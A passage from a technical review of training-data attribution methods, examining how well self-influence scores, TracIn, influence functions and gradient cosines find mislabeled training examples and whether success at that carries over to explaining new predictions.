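Early in training, the model has learned general patterns that contradict the wrong label, so the mislabeled example has a high loss and a large gradient. By the end, the model has memorized the label, so the final checkpoint alone would score the clean example four times as high as the mislabeled one. Summed over all three checkpoints, the mislabeled example's score is about sixteen times the clean one's, and nearly all of it comes from the first two checkpoints.

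This was the case in the CIFAR-10 comparison, where 5,000 of the 50,000 training labels had been flipped. The network reproduced 99.6% of the 50,000 labels and got only about 200 wrong, so it had memorized at least 4,800 of the flipped ones. Methods that used only the finished model therefore had to detect label errors that barely showed in its loss.

Garima and colleagues give evidence for this account. They advise against choosing checkpoints after training has converged, because the gradients are tiny by then, and they warn that using only the final model could give noisy scores. On MNIST, they compared TracIn computed from every training step with versions that use a single checkpoint. A checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last one did. This comparison used test influence, so the benefit of earlier checkpoints isn't confined to the self-influence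 test.

They also found that different checkpoints expose different errors. On CIFAR-10, the 30th checkpoint put more mislabeled deer and frogs near the top, while the 150th put more trucks there, probably because the network learns the classes at different times. The step sizes mattered much less. Giving all the checkpoints equal weight produced similar results, even though the training schedule had cut the step size at the last checkpoint to a thousandth of its value at the 30th. This would be expected if the late gradients contribute little.

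*The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (Ko, Kang and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence. Ko and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images after giving 20% of them random labels. Someone checking the images in the order ranked by influence functions would have had to check 75% of them to find 80% of the wrong labels, which is barely better than checking at random. Reversing the order did not help. Ko and colleagues explain that influence functions and TracIn both reduce to the size of an example's gradient when they score it against itself, and that this size can be smaller for mislabeled images than for clean ones, as in the last row of the table. Their own method, which updates the model for several steps and measures how much the loss on each example changes, did much better.

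The distinction between methods that follow training and methods that use only the final model has since become standard. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) sorts the methods it compares this way, with TracIn in the first group and influence functions in the second. The distinction also fits the MNIST result of Panda and colleagues, whose new method collects gradients throughout training and performed as well as TracIn. It may also help explain why TracIn was barely better than chance on ResNet-18 in the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, who used only the final checkpoint to save computation.

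A high score on the test may therefore reflect the choice of checkpoints more than the attribution formula. A researcher could separate the two by adding up each example's training loss over the same checkpoints and ranking the examples by the total. This baseline needs no gradients, and judging by the arithmetic, it would probably come close to matching last-layer TracIn.

### Identical explanations, different test results

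Barshan and colleagues define relative influence slightly differently from the cosine form. They divide the influence function by the rescaled gradient length of the training example only. The self-score is then g · H⁻¹g divided by its own square root, which is the square root of g · H⁻¹g. Taking a square root doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so this version ranks the examples in the test exactly as the influence function does.

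The cosine form also divides by the rescaled gradient length of the explained example. For any given prediction, that length is the same for every training example, so both versions return the same ranked list of proponents and opponents. Yet on the self-influence test, the cosine form performs at chance, while the other version does as well as the influence function.

They differ because the test uses each training example in turn as the example to be explained. A divisor that is constant within one explanation then varies from example to example and can determine the whole ranking.

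A researcher can repair the gradient cosine in the same way, by dividing the dot product by the length of the training example's gradient alone. In the worked example, the self-scores are then 0.22 for review A and 2.85 for review B, so the review with the wrong label ranks first. The scores for the explained review are 0.199 for A and 0.063 for B, in the same proportion as the cosines. This version passes the test and still gives A as the explanation. The cosine's failure in the test is no evidence against its explanations, because a researcher can remove the failure without changing any of them.

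The choice of what to explain raises a similar problem. The 2026 paper by Li and colleagues replaces the loss on the explained example with a soft margin, a measure of how strongly the model favors the label over the alternatives. The soft margin is a strictly decreasing function of the loss, so it gives exactly the same ranking of training examples for each explained input. But the two can rank examples differently in the self-influence test. If the margin is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), switching to it divides each example's self-score by that example's own 1 − p. In a logistic regression, the dot product's self-score then changes from (1 − p)²‖x‖² to (1 − p)‖x‖². An example with 1 − p at 0.9 and a squared input length of 1 scores 0.81 under the loss and 0.9 under the margin. Another with 1 − p at 0.3 and a squared length of 4 scores 0.36 under the loss and 1.2 under the margin, so the order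 of the two examples reverses.

### Adjustments in the 2025 papers

Two of the 2025 papers change their scores before running the test. In the paper on weighting the parts of a network, Li and colleagues divide each self-influence score by the sum of the scores of the top-ranked training examples, using the top 10 for ResNet-18 and the top 100 for ViT-B/16.

Dividing every example's score by the same sum could not change the ranking or the AUC. The adjustment can only matter if each example has its own sum, presumably taken over the training examples that influence it most. On this reading, the adjusted score measures how much of the strongest influence on an example comes from the example itself. Suppose two images both have a self-score of 8. If the ten strongest influences on one of them add up to 10, its adjusted score is 0.8. If the other has many similar images with the same label,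 its ten strongest influences might add up to 60, and its adjusted score would be 0.13. This seems a sensible way to find wrong labels, since few similar images share a mislabeled image's label. It would even let the gradient cosine rank examples, because the divisor would vary although the self-score is always 1.

But it also means that the test no longer measures plain self-influence. The researchers chose the 10 and the 100 because these numbers worked best on this same test, which they could check because they had planted the errors themselves. A developer cleaning real data doesn't know where the errors are, so the reported AUCs are probably somewhat higher than the developer could expect.

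Their main proposal is to learn weights for the parts of the network. With these weights, the gradient dot product of an example with itself becomes a weighted sum of the squared gradient lengths in each part. The weighting raised the AUC by 0.12 on ViT-B/16 and by 0.07 on ResNet-18, so some layers evidently carry more information about wrong labels than others. The weights affect only how much each length counts, because the angle between an example's gradient and itself is zero within each part.

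The other adjustment is the altered label that Yang and colleagues construct for each training example. They move the model's parameters one step in the direction that raises the loss on that example, then use the resulting model's prediction as the altered label. The step is proportional to the length of the example's gradient, so gradient length affects the score here too, before any attribution. Their formula measures contributions to an example's error, so a helpful example gets a negative score, and they reverse the sign before ranking.

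### Random scores can pass the test

The self-influence test uses only self-scores, which strictly limits what it can detect. All the scores can be arranged in a table with a row for every example that a developer might want explained and a column for every training example. Each cell holds the score of one training example for one explained example. For the 10,000 film-review sentences, the part of the table that compares training sentences with each other has 100 million cells. The test uses only the 10,000 cells on the diagonal, where each sentence is scored against itself. Explaining a new prediction requires the scores in that example's row, and the test uses none of them.

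If we keep any method's self-scores and replace every other number in the table with a random one, the test still ranks the examples in the same order, because it sorts them by self-score. The detection curve and the AUC also stay the same, since they depend only on this ranking and the record of flipped labels. So does the accuracy after correction and retraining, because the inspector corrects the same labels in the same order. But every explanation of a new prediction is now a random list, in which the training sentence with the highest original score has a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing among the first five.

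This proves that even a perfect result on the test guarantees nothing about explanations of new predictions. A defender of the test could reply that nobody would build such a method, and that real methods compute all their scores with the same formula, so the self-scores carry some information about the rest of the table. With the dot product, for example, the score between two examples can never exceed the square root of the product of their self-scores. In the worked example, the explained review has a self-score of 0.04, so A's influence on it can be at most 0.0442 and B's at most 0.57. The actual values are 0.0440 and 0.18.

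This kind of limit restricts how large a score can be, but it doesn't show which examples come near it. The argument also works without breaking the formula. Instead of inserting random numbers, we can give each gradient a random direction and keep its length. The scores are still dot products of one vector per example, so they obey the same limit. All the self-scores stay the same, but the original angles between gradients, which determine whether a training example is relevant to a particular prediction, are lost.

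A programming error could have a similar effect. Many methods save memory by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens the gradient but roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. This works only if the gradients for training examples and new inputs are multiplied by the same matrix. If a programmer drew a fresh matrix for the new inputs, their scores would be mostly noise. The self-influence test would not reveal the mistake, because it uses only the training gradients, which were all multiplied by the same matrix.

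The simplest version of the argument doesn't apply to Li and colleagues' 2025 adjustment, because random numbers would change the sums they divide by. Shuffling avoids this problem. Keeping the self-score in each row and reassigning the other scores to the wrong training examples leaves the sum of the top ten and the adjusted score unchanged, even though the explanation now lists the wrong examples.

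Researchers can also look for flipped labels using a method that depends on the other cells. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* ranks training examples by self-influence and also by validation influence, their effect on the loss over a separate set of examples. Replacing the scores in the other cells with random numbers would reduce the validation-influence ranking to chance but wouldn't change the self-influence ranking.

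## What a high self-influence score reveals about an example

There is a good case for using the self-influence test to evaluate label cleaning, because it measures performance on the actual task, even if a method's scores are useless for explaining new predictions. This argument assumes that high scores come mainly from wrong labels and that the errors researchers plant behave like the errors people make.

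### Memorization

A model has memorized an example if it gets the example right only when it has trained on it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure this with a definition that Feldman had proposed a year earlier in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019):

memorization = P(correct, trained with the example) − P(correct, trained without it)

"Correct" means the model predicts the label recorded in the training data, even if that label is wrong. The probabilities account for the random choices in training, such as the initial parameters. Suppose a photograph is labeled "bee". If 99% of models trained on it predict "bee", and 15% of models trained without it do, its score is 0.84. Feldman and Zhang point out that this score is the example's influence on itself, measured in accuracy instead of loss. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, defines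 memorization as self-influence.

Computing the score by deleting one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead estimated every image's score from the same 4,000 networks, each trained on a random 70% of the training images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Each image was in the training data of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its score.

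Large networks fit nearly all their training labels, so the first probability, that a model trained on the example predicts its label, is usually close to one. The score is then roughly the share of models that get the label wrong when trained without the example. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore objects that the score measures generalization from the other data, not memorization. This objection matters little for label cleaning, where the developer wants to know whether the rest of the data supports a label.

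Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut in which they trained a network once on all the data, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained only that layer on the random subsets. The number of training images with a score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The earlier layers had already moved memorized images close to others with the same label, so the last layer had almost nothing left to memorize. This may partly explain why influence functions that used only the last layer of the finished network did so badly in the 2020 comparison on CIFAR-10.

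### Leverage in linear regression

Linear regression has an exact formula for how deleting a point changes its residual e, the gap between its recorded and fitted values. The point's leverage h, which lies between 0 and 1, is how much its fitted value rises when its recorded value rises by one. Deleting the point and refitting the line changes its residual to e/(1 − h).

Suppose a courier firm predicts delivery fees from distance with a line through the origin. Four parcels traveled 1 km and cost €1 each. A fifth traveled 4 km and has a recorded fee of €8. The best-fitting rate is €1.80 per km, which misses every fee by €0.80, so a ranking by training loss can't separate the parcels. For a line through the origin, a point's leverage is its squared distance divided by the sum of all the squared distances. The leverage is 0.05 (1/20) for each short trip and 0.8 (16/20) for the long one.

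Deleting the long trip raises its residual from €0.80 to 0.80/0.2 = €4. You can check this from the other four trips, which imply a rate of €1 per km and a fee of €4. Deleting a short trip raises its residual only to €0.84. With squared error as the loss, the long trip's self-influence is 16 − 0.64 = 15.36, about 220 times that of a short trip.

The €8 could be a typing error, or the firm could really charge double for remote addresses. The score would be 15.36 in both cases.

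An influence function ranks the trips correctly here but gets the size of the changes wrong. It estimates the change in squared error as 2he², which gives 0.064 for a short trip (the true value is 0.069) and 1.02 for the long one. It assumes that the fit responds to deleting a point as it would to a tiny change in that point's weight, and this assumption is least accurate for the points with the most leverage.

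### What else raises the score

When Feldman and Zhang looked at images with scores near one, they found mislabeled images, but also atypical and highly ambiguous ones. In a set of film reviews, the highest-scoring examples might include a rave review labeled "negative", a correctly labeled review in a dialect that no other reviewer uses, a review praising the acting but criticizing the script, and a scrap of web-page code. The developer should correct the label on the rave review, keep the dialect review, perhaps get another opinion on the mixed review, and delete the code.

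Mistaking useful examples of rare groups for mislabeled ones, and deleting them, can lower test accuracy. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Deleting them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while deleting the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang picked out memorized training images that each raised the accuracy on some test image of the same class by at least 15 points. Removing these training images lowered accuracy on the 888 test images that had benefited from them from 72% to 45%. *SoK* describes mislabeled examples and useful examples of rare groups as "statistically indistinguishable" during training, a conclusion it takes from Feldman's theory.

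Unusual inputs are less of a problem than one might expect. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) compared self-influence with three scores based on a training example's effect on clean validation data in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, first presented at a 2024 workshop. They computed all four scores with last-layer TracIn on three image datasets and three tabular ones. Self-influence was the best at finding randomly flipped labels. It did worse when they flipped fewer labels, and much worse when all the errors were in one class.

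None of the four scores found images that Myrtakis and colleagues had corrupted with stripes or altered brightness. The scores also missed a group of clothing pictures added to a set of handwritten digits and labeled as one of the digits. The network learned to give the clothing pictures that label with 100% accuracy. The pictures resemble one another, so each probably supports the label of the rest, and deleting one would change little. It helps label cleaning that such anomalies don't fill the top of the list, but a developer can't rely on self-influence to find bad data in general.

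The same mutual support can lower the self-influence of examples that a model has memorized. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a small language model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, on random halves of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Most records were unique, but 100 of them appeared in five versions that differed by about one token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. The records with near-duplicates had an average self-influence of 0.495, compared with 1.410 for unique records. Yet when given only the question, the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates far more closely, with an average similarity score of 0.363 compared with 0.070. A self-influence ranking would probably also miss a labeling error that somebody has copied several times.

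Researchers still use this kind of score to define memorization in language models, as *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) does. By that definition, the near-duplicated answers, which are easier to extract, count as less memorized than the unique ones.

### Planted errors and real ones

The result hardest to reconcile with the defense comes from Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023). *Make Every Example Count* compared planted errors with real ones in Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Experts had checked 205 of its examples. When Bejan and colleagues shuffled 10% of the labels, 94% of the planted errors ranked in the top 30% by self-influence, but only 29% ranked in the top 20%. They suspect that more harmful outliers already in the data ranked higher. None of the examples that the experts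 had marked as wrongly labeled was in the top 20%, and most were in the middle or at the bottom.

The sample is small, with only about 33 wrong examples if it matches the dataset's overall error rate of 16%. But the result has a plausible explanation. People tend to repeat the same understandable mistakes, so other examples may support a human error, while hardly any support a random one.

Newer evidence on images shows a smaller gap between human and random label errors. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, used a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, 17% of them wrong. Self-influence computed on the final model separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.837. With random errors in 20% of the labels for the same images, the AUC was 0.912. Summing self-influence over five checkpoints, as TracIn does, raised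 the AUC to 0.985 for both. Self-influence can therefore sometimes find human errors, but a test with random errors can overstate how well a method will find them.

### Stability between training runs

If retraining the model produces a different list of suspect examples, a developer has reason to doubt both lists. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, ran the self-influence test on 50 versions of a small image classifier, using the last five checkpoints from each of ten random starts. The share of flipped labels found at a given point in the ranking varied widely between versions. They conclude that scores from a single model are an unreliable way to find wrong labels. Their datasets had only 150 and 500 images, with 15 and 50 flipped labels, so in the smaller one, finding one more flipped label raises the share found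 by almost seven percentage points.

Bejan and colleagues got more favorable results with larger models. They trained each model twice, changing the batch size, data order and random starting point, and compared the 10% of examples with the highest self-influence in each run. For LongT5, a pre-trained language model adapted to Natural Questions, the two runs shared 78% to 88% of these examples, depending on the method and the layers. For a translation model trained from scratch on noisy web data, the overlap was only 41% to 65%. Both overlaps were higher than in an earlier result for test influence, where the overlap never exceeded 33%.

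Changing the model reduced the overlap more. Between LongT5's base and large versions, it was 68% with scores from the first layers and 42% with scores from the last ones. The score therefore depends partly on the model, not only on the data. Averaging over many networks makes scores more stable. Feldman and Zhang's scores, which draw on thousands of networks, were highly consistent between repeated estimates and similar across several architectures.

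### Filtering by self-influence

Bejan and colleagues also tested whether removing the examples with the highest self-influence produces a better model. The table gives results for some of the amounts they removed, using the best choice of layers for each. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and F1 here measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Training data | Test data | Share kept | Trained on all data | Trained on filtered data |
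|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl (web translations) | News translations | 10% | 21.36 BLEU | 30.45 BLEU |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 95% | 20.55 F1 | 23.52 F1 |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 90% | 63.97 F1 | 63.06 F1 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 98% | 80.17 F1 | 79.72 F1 |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | Wikipedia comments | 95% | 92.61% accuracy | 93.15% accuracy |
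| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | Comments from another source | 90% | 95.28% accuracy | 95.42% accuracy |

Filtering helped most when the test data came from a different source than the training data, and it hurt slightly on the two question-answering datasets when both came from the same source. Bejan and colleagues suggest that a model can benefit from learning systematic errors if the test data contain them too. The large gain in translation also depended partly on a separate, cleaner dataset. The model that scored the web translations had trained on that dataset, so the scores measured how badly each sentence pair fitted that model rather than how far a model had memorized the pair.

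They got better results than filtering on both datasets by keeping all the data and letting an algorithm learn, during training, how often to draw from each band of the ranking. On Natural Questions this raised F1 to 64.33, slightly above the score from ordinary training on all the data. On the Wikipedia comments, the algorithm drew heavily on the examples with the highest self-influence throughout training, so many of them were evidently worth learning from.

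The same idea works on unlabeled text. In *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023) found that sentences with scrambled word order had much higher scores than the originals. Text from an unfamiliar domain also scored much higher. They then removed the highest-scoring text from a multilingual web collection and trained a new language model on the rest. Its F1 on one question-answering benchmark was 73.40, compared with 72.33 without any removal and 70.17 when they removed the lowest-scoring text instead.

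But a filter that penalizes unfamiliar domains also removes good text on rare subjects. Thakkar and colleagues partly avoid this with a second method. It gives high-scoring text more weight early in training, when the text is likely to be new to the model, and less weight later, when it is more likely to be noise.

### Cheaper detectors

In Koh and Liang's spam experiment, self-influence did better than training loss, which takes less compute, but the model was a logistic regression, which can't memorize as freely as a deep network. Li and colleagues (the 2026 paper on wrong labels) made a much broader comparison. They scored the same examples from the same models in 22 image settings and 9 text settings. The table shows the average AUCs.

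| Score | What it needs | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | Final model | 0.827 | 0.556 |
| Training loss | Final model | 0.838 | 0.564 |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | 0.935 | 0.760 |
| Label-swap score | Final model | 0.949 | 0.723 |

On the final model, self-influence was slightly worse than loss on average, and both were close to chance on text. TracIn did far better, but on images an early checkpoint would have given most of that lead. In eight image settings, Li and colleagues also ranked examples by their loss after two passes through the data. This ranking beat TracIn in seven and trailed it by 0.001 in the eighth. With 60% random errors, the AUC was 0.992 for early loss and 0.842 for TracIn.

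The timing of checkpoints can hurt TracIn in other settings too. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023) compares TracIn with a score that requires no trained model, using two image datasets with 20% wrong labels. TracIn did better on CIFAR-100 but worse on FashionMNIST, the easier dataset. The paper attributes the FashionMNIST result to TracIn's first checkpoint coming after 20 passes through the data, when the network had probably already memorized some of the wrong labels.

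A developer who can't choose the best moment could use the summed loss from the previous section. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes one version, the average of an example's losses at the end of every pass, as an efficient substitute for Feldman and Zhang's memorization score.

Another option is to use models that weren't trained on the example. Confident learning, a standard way to find label errors, splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. It flags an example as a possible error if the recorded label gets a low probability. This probability is close to the second term of the memorization score, but computing it takes a few training runs instead of thousands. Li and colleagues used four, and the average AUC across the 11 image settings where they tried it was 0.969. In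 the same settings, self-influence on the final model averaged 0.834 and TracIn 0.934.

The label-swap score, Li and colleagues' method, uses the same kind of gradient as self-influence but ignores its overall size. It records how the gradient's magnitude is spread across the network's parameters and compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class. It then changes the example's label to the closest other class and checks whether the pattern fits better. Memorizing a wrong label shrinks the gradient but leaves much of the pattern intact, so a cat picture labeled "dog" still stands out at the end of training. On the final model, this score beat self-influence in all 31 settings.

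## Whether success on the test carries over to explaining other predictions

A method that gives random explanations can still pass the self-influence test, but nobody would build one on purpose. The practical question is whether the methods researchers use do equally well at finding wrong labels and at explaining new predictions.

### Asking for an example of the same class

Hanawa and colleagues designed two tests that use inputs from outside the training set. In the identical-class test, a method scores every training example for its relevance to a new input, and it passes if the top example belongs to the class the model predicted. For example, the method fails if the model predicts "cat" and the top example is a picture of a dog.

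The identical-subclass test is harder. The researchers randomly sort the existing classes into two new ones, A and B, and train a model to tell A from B. A method passes if its top example comes from the same original class as the input. If cats and frogs are both in A, a frog doesn't count as an explanation for a cat, even though they share a label. The test uses only inputs that the model classifies correctly. It also assumes that the model still distinguishes cats from frogs internally. Plots of the hidden layers supported this, showing fairly clear clusters for two of the datasets and vaguer ones for two others.

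Hanawa and colleagues used six datasets: two of images (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two of text (questions and news articles) and two of tabular data. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each, plus a larger network on CIFAR-10. For each model, they sampled 500 test inputs and recorded the share that passed, then repeated the procedure 10 times with newly trained models.

The table gives the average success rates. A randomly chosen training example would pass about 17% of the time if all classes were equally common. The Fisher kernel has the same form as the influence function, but uses the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian.

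| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass | Self-influence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 | Can rank examples |
| Fisher kernel | 0.226 | 0.180 | Can rank examples |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 | Can rank examples |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 | All examples tie |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 | All examples tie |
| Cosine of last-layer features | 0.888 | 0.636 | All examples tie |
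| Cosine of raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 | All examples tie |

Of the five scores that use gradients, the gradient cosine and relative influence did best on both tests. These are the two that give every example the same self-score, so they perform at chance on the self-influence test. If these results are taken at face value, a researcher who chose a method by how well it finds flipped labels would reject the two best gradient scores for explaining new predictions.

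The success rates behind these averages differ widely between models. The influence function passed the identical-class test for 86% of questions when the model was a logistic regression, but for only 9% of MNIST digits and 10% of CIFAR-10 images when it was a small convolutional network. Both image datasets have ten classes, so those rates are no better than chance. The gradient dot product's success rate ranged from 26% to 100%, while the gradient cosine's never fell below 97%.

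### A few examples with long gradients

Hanawa and colleagues trace the failures to gradient length. The influence function, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product can each be written as the dot product of two vectors, one for the explained input and one for the training example. For a given input, these methods therefore rank each training example by the length of its vector times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

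A long enough vector makes up for a poor match, as with the mislabeled review in the earlier example. When the prediction is for a picture of a cat, a training picture of a truck with a cosine of only 0.04 can rank first, ahead of a perfectly matching cat picture, if the truck's vector is 30 times as long.

This happened on CIFAR-10 with the small convolutional network. The three scores selected the very few training images that had extremely long vectors, and the same images came first for many inputs of different classes.

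Barshan and colleagues had developed relative influence to deal with the same problem. They write that influence functions often return examples that are "atypical or misclassified, and otherwise unrelated to the test sample". Under an ordinary influence function, an outlier that shifts the whole model can score highly for almost any input. Relative influence instead selects the training example with the largest effect on the explained input, subject to a limit on how much the model may change overall.

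They don't consider relative influence better for every purpose, and they suggest a large user study to learn more about the strengths of each method. A data scientist who suspects that the training set contains spurious examples, for instance, might want to see both lists.

The software toolkit *quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024), which evaluates attribution methods, includes a direct measure of this problem called top-k cardinality. It counts the distinct training examples across all the explanations and divides by the largest number possible. In Barshan and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, influence functions score 0.10 and relative influence scores 0.53. But random lists would score about 0.63, so a high score doesn't mean the explanations are right.

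Hanawa and colleagues' results further support the diagnosis. Replacing a dot product with a cosine raised the average success rate on both tests, whether the vectors were gradients, hidden features or raw inputs. For raw inputs, the identical-class rate rose from 0.336 to 0.669.

Gradient length doesn't explain every failure, though. On CIFAR-10, switching from the influence function to relative influence raised the identical-class rate only from 0.10 to 0.12 for the small network, and from 0.09 to 0.13 for logistic regression. The same correction raised the Fisher kernel's rate from 0.20 to 0.93 and 0.99. The influence function's larger problem on CIFAR-10 was probably the inverse Hessian, or the way the researchers estimated it. Relative influence's average of 0.779 combines results above 0.95 on text with results close to chance on CIFAR-10.

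### How labels help a method pass

The identical-class test also has an arithmetic bias. Hanawa and colleagues show that, for logistic regression, the gradient cosine is the product of the cosine between the inputs and the cosine between the residuals. A residual lists the model's errors on each class, and its only negative entry is the one for the example's own label. Two examples with the same label therefore never have a negative residual cosine, while two with different labels often do.

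With only two classes, the residual cosine is always 1 for matching labels and −1 for different ones. If the features can't be negative, as with word counts, the input cosine can't be negative either, so no training example from the other class can get a positive score. The gradient cosine then passes the identical-class test almost automatically, because its calculation includes the training label.

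The gradient dot product has the same sign as the cosine, which may explain why it also scored 1.00 with logistic regression on three of the six datasets. Its low average comes mostly from the neural networks and one of the tabular datasets.

The identical-subclass test is more informative because cats and frogs now share a label. Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual cosine alone scored close to chance on this test. The full gradient cosine still scored highest, at 0.753, but by a much smaller margin. A cosine computed over all the hidden layers scored 0.738, and comparing raw inputs scored 0.621, close to the score for relative influence.

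The raw-input score doesn't use the model, but it did better than the influence function on both tests. So a developer can't use either test to determine whether an explanation is faithful. Hanawa and colleagues offer the tests only as minimum requirements for plausibility, because users who see an apparently illogical explanation may stop trusting a model even when it is right.

The test of faithfulness was a model randomization test, which ranked the training examples for each input twice, once with the trained model and once with a model whose parameters were random. If a score reflects the model, the two rankings should have little in common. All five gradient scores passed and the raw-input scores failed. This confirms that the gradient scores depend on the model but doesn't show which of them is the most faithful, so the ranking in the table is based entirely on plausibility.

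### When the best explanation comes from another class

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, call the class tests misleading. They argue that examples of one class can help a model recognize another by providing a contrast. A model learning to detect cats needs pictures without cats as much as pictures with them, and either kind could have the most influence on a new prediction. They reject the identical-subclass test for similar reasons.

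Some training pictures of dogs helped Koh and Liang's classifier recognize a fish. If one of those pictures had ranked first, the identical-class test would have counted a probably faithful explanation as a failure.

This is a good reason not to treat 0.372 as a measure of the influence function's accuracy. But it doesn't fully explain the result, because contrast alone doesn't account for the same few images ranking first for so many different inputs. That ranking might still be correct, since an outlier with a long gradient can have a real effect on many predictions, as the mislabeled review did in the earlier worked example. The class tests can't distinguish a method that correctly reports such an outlier from one that overestimates its effect.

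K and Søgaard also object to a related check, the identical-instance test. If the explained input is an exact copy of a training example, the test requires that example to rank first. Their counterexample is a drawing of two classes separated by a decision boundary, the line where the model's prediction changes. Deleting the explained point, a triangle, hardly moves the boundary. Deleting another point, marked with a plus sign, moves it a long way and can change the loss on the triangle much more, in which case the plus sign is the stronger influence. K and Søgaard conclude that the test is valid only for a model that memorizes all its training examples.

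A small change to the earlier courier example confirms this. Suppose three parcels traveled 1 km for €1 each, a fourth traveled 1 km for €2, and a fifth traveled 4 km for €8. The best-fitting line through the origin has a rate of €1.85 per km, so its squared error on the €2 parcel is 0.0225.

| Parcel deleted | New rate per km | Squared error on the €2 parcel | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The €2 parcel itself | €1.84 | 0.025 | +0.002 |
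| The 4 km parcel | €1.25 | 0.563 | +0.540 |

Both parcels are proponents of the €2 prediction, but the long-trip parcel has over 200 times as much influence on that prediction as the €2 parcel does. A method that ranked the €2 parcel first would be wrong about what determined the prediction.

The gradient cosine always passes the identical-instance test, because an example's cosine with an exact copy is 1, the maximum. Passing is therefore no evidence in its favor. But K and Søgaard's example doesn't undermine the self-influence test, which compares examples' self-scores with each other and doesn't require an example to be its own strongest influence.

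### How much of the reversal survives

Some of the apparent conflict between the tests comes from how researchers define the cosine. The one-sided version described earlier divides the gradient dot product by the length of the training example's gradient alone. It gives the same explanations as the full cosine, so it would have the same success rates, 0.996 and 0.753.

Its self-score is the length of the example's gradient, while the dot product's is the squared length. Both put the examples in the same order, so the one-sided cosine and the dot product find exactly the same flipped labels at every point in the ranking. This gives a direct comparison between methods that the self-influence test can't tell apart:

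| Scores with identical results on the self-influence test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient dot product, divided by the training gradient's length | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence function, divided by the training gradient's rescaled length | 0.779 | 0.659 |

Barshan and colleagues use the one-sided correction to define relative influence, and *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) tests a similar score that uses gradients of the model's output instead of its loss.

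A method can be good at both finding wrong labels and explaining predictions, so the reversal doesn't show that methods good at the first are bad at the second. But the self-influence test can't detect a difference that almost doubles the success rate on the identical-subclass test. K and Søgaard's objections don't affect this conclusion. Even if the dot product's explanations were more faithful, the self-influence test would still give both versions the same result, and a developer would need other evidence to choose between them.

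Leave-one-out effects may not provide that evidence reliably, because K and Søgaard found them very unstable. They trained small networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 training images, and the letter A from B, using about 800. They compared leave-one-out effects between models that differed only in their initial parameters. The average rank correlation for the same test input was 0.037 on the digits and 0.004 on the letters. The top 10% of training examples overlapped by 19% on the digits and 12% on the letters, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

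The gradient cosine was much more consistent, with rank correlations of 0.867 and 0.824. A single set of leave-one-out effects therefore can't serve as the correct answer, although the cosine's consistency doesn't make it accurate. Averaging the effects over 20 models raised the rank correlation only from 0.050 to 0.130 on the digits and didn't improve it on the letters. The models were at least 95% accurate on these easy tasks, so deleting one image probably changed very little compared with the random variation between training runs.

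### Finding wrong labels and filtering data

The best evidence that finding wrong labels predicts success elsewhere comes from data filtering. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) studied which layers of a language model give the most useful influence scores. Testing each choice properly meant filtering the training data and retraining the model, so they proposed a measure that takes less compute, the noise detection rate. This is the share of planted label errors that a method ranks among the least helpful training examples.

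To test it, they planted errors in eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, and fine-tuned language models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each choice of layers and influence score, they removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores, retrained the model and measured its best test accuracy. They repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds.

The table shows the rank correlation between the noise detection rate and this accuracy, as a range over five influence scores. The rows are three ways to combine the scores from different layers and validation examples. In voting, each validation example that the model predicts correctly gives the most votes to the training example with the lowest influence on it, one fewer to the next lowest, and so on.

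| How the scores are combined | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Sum of ranks | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Voting | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

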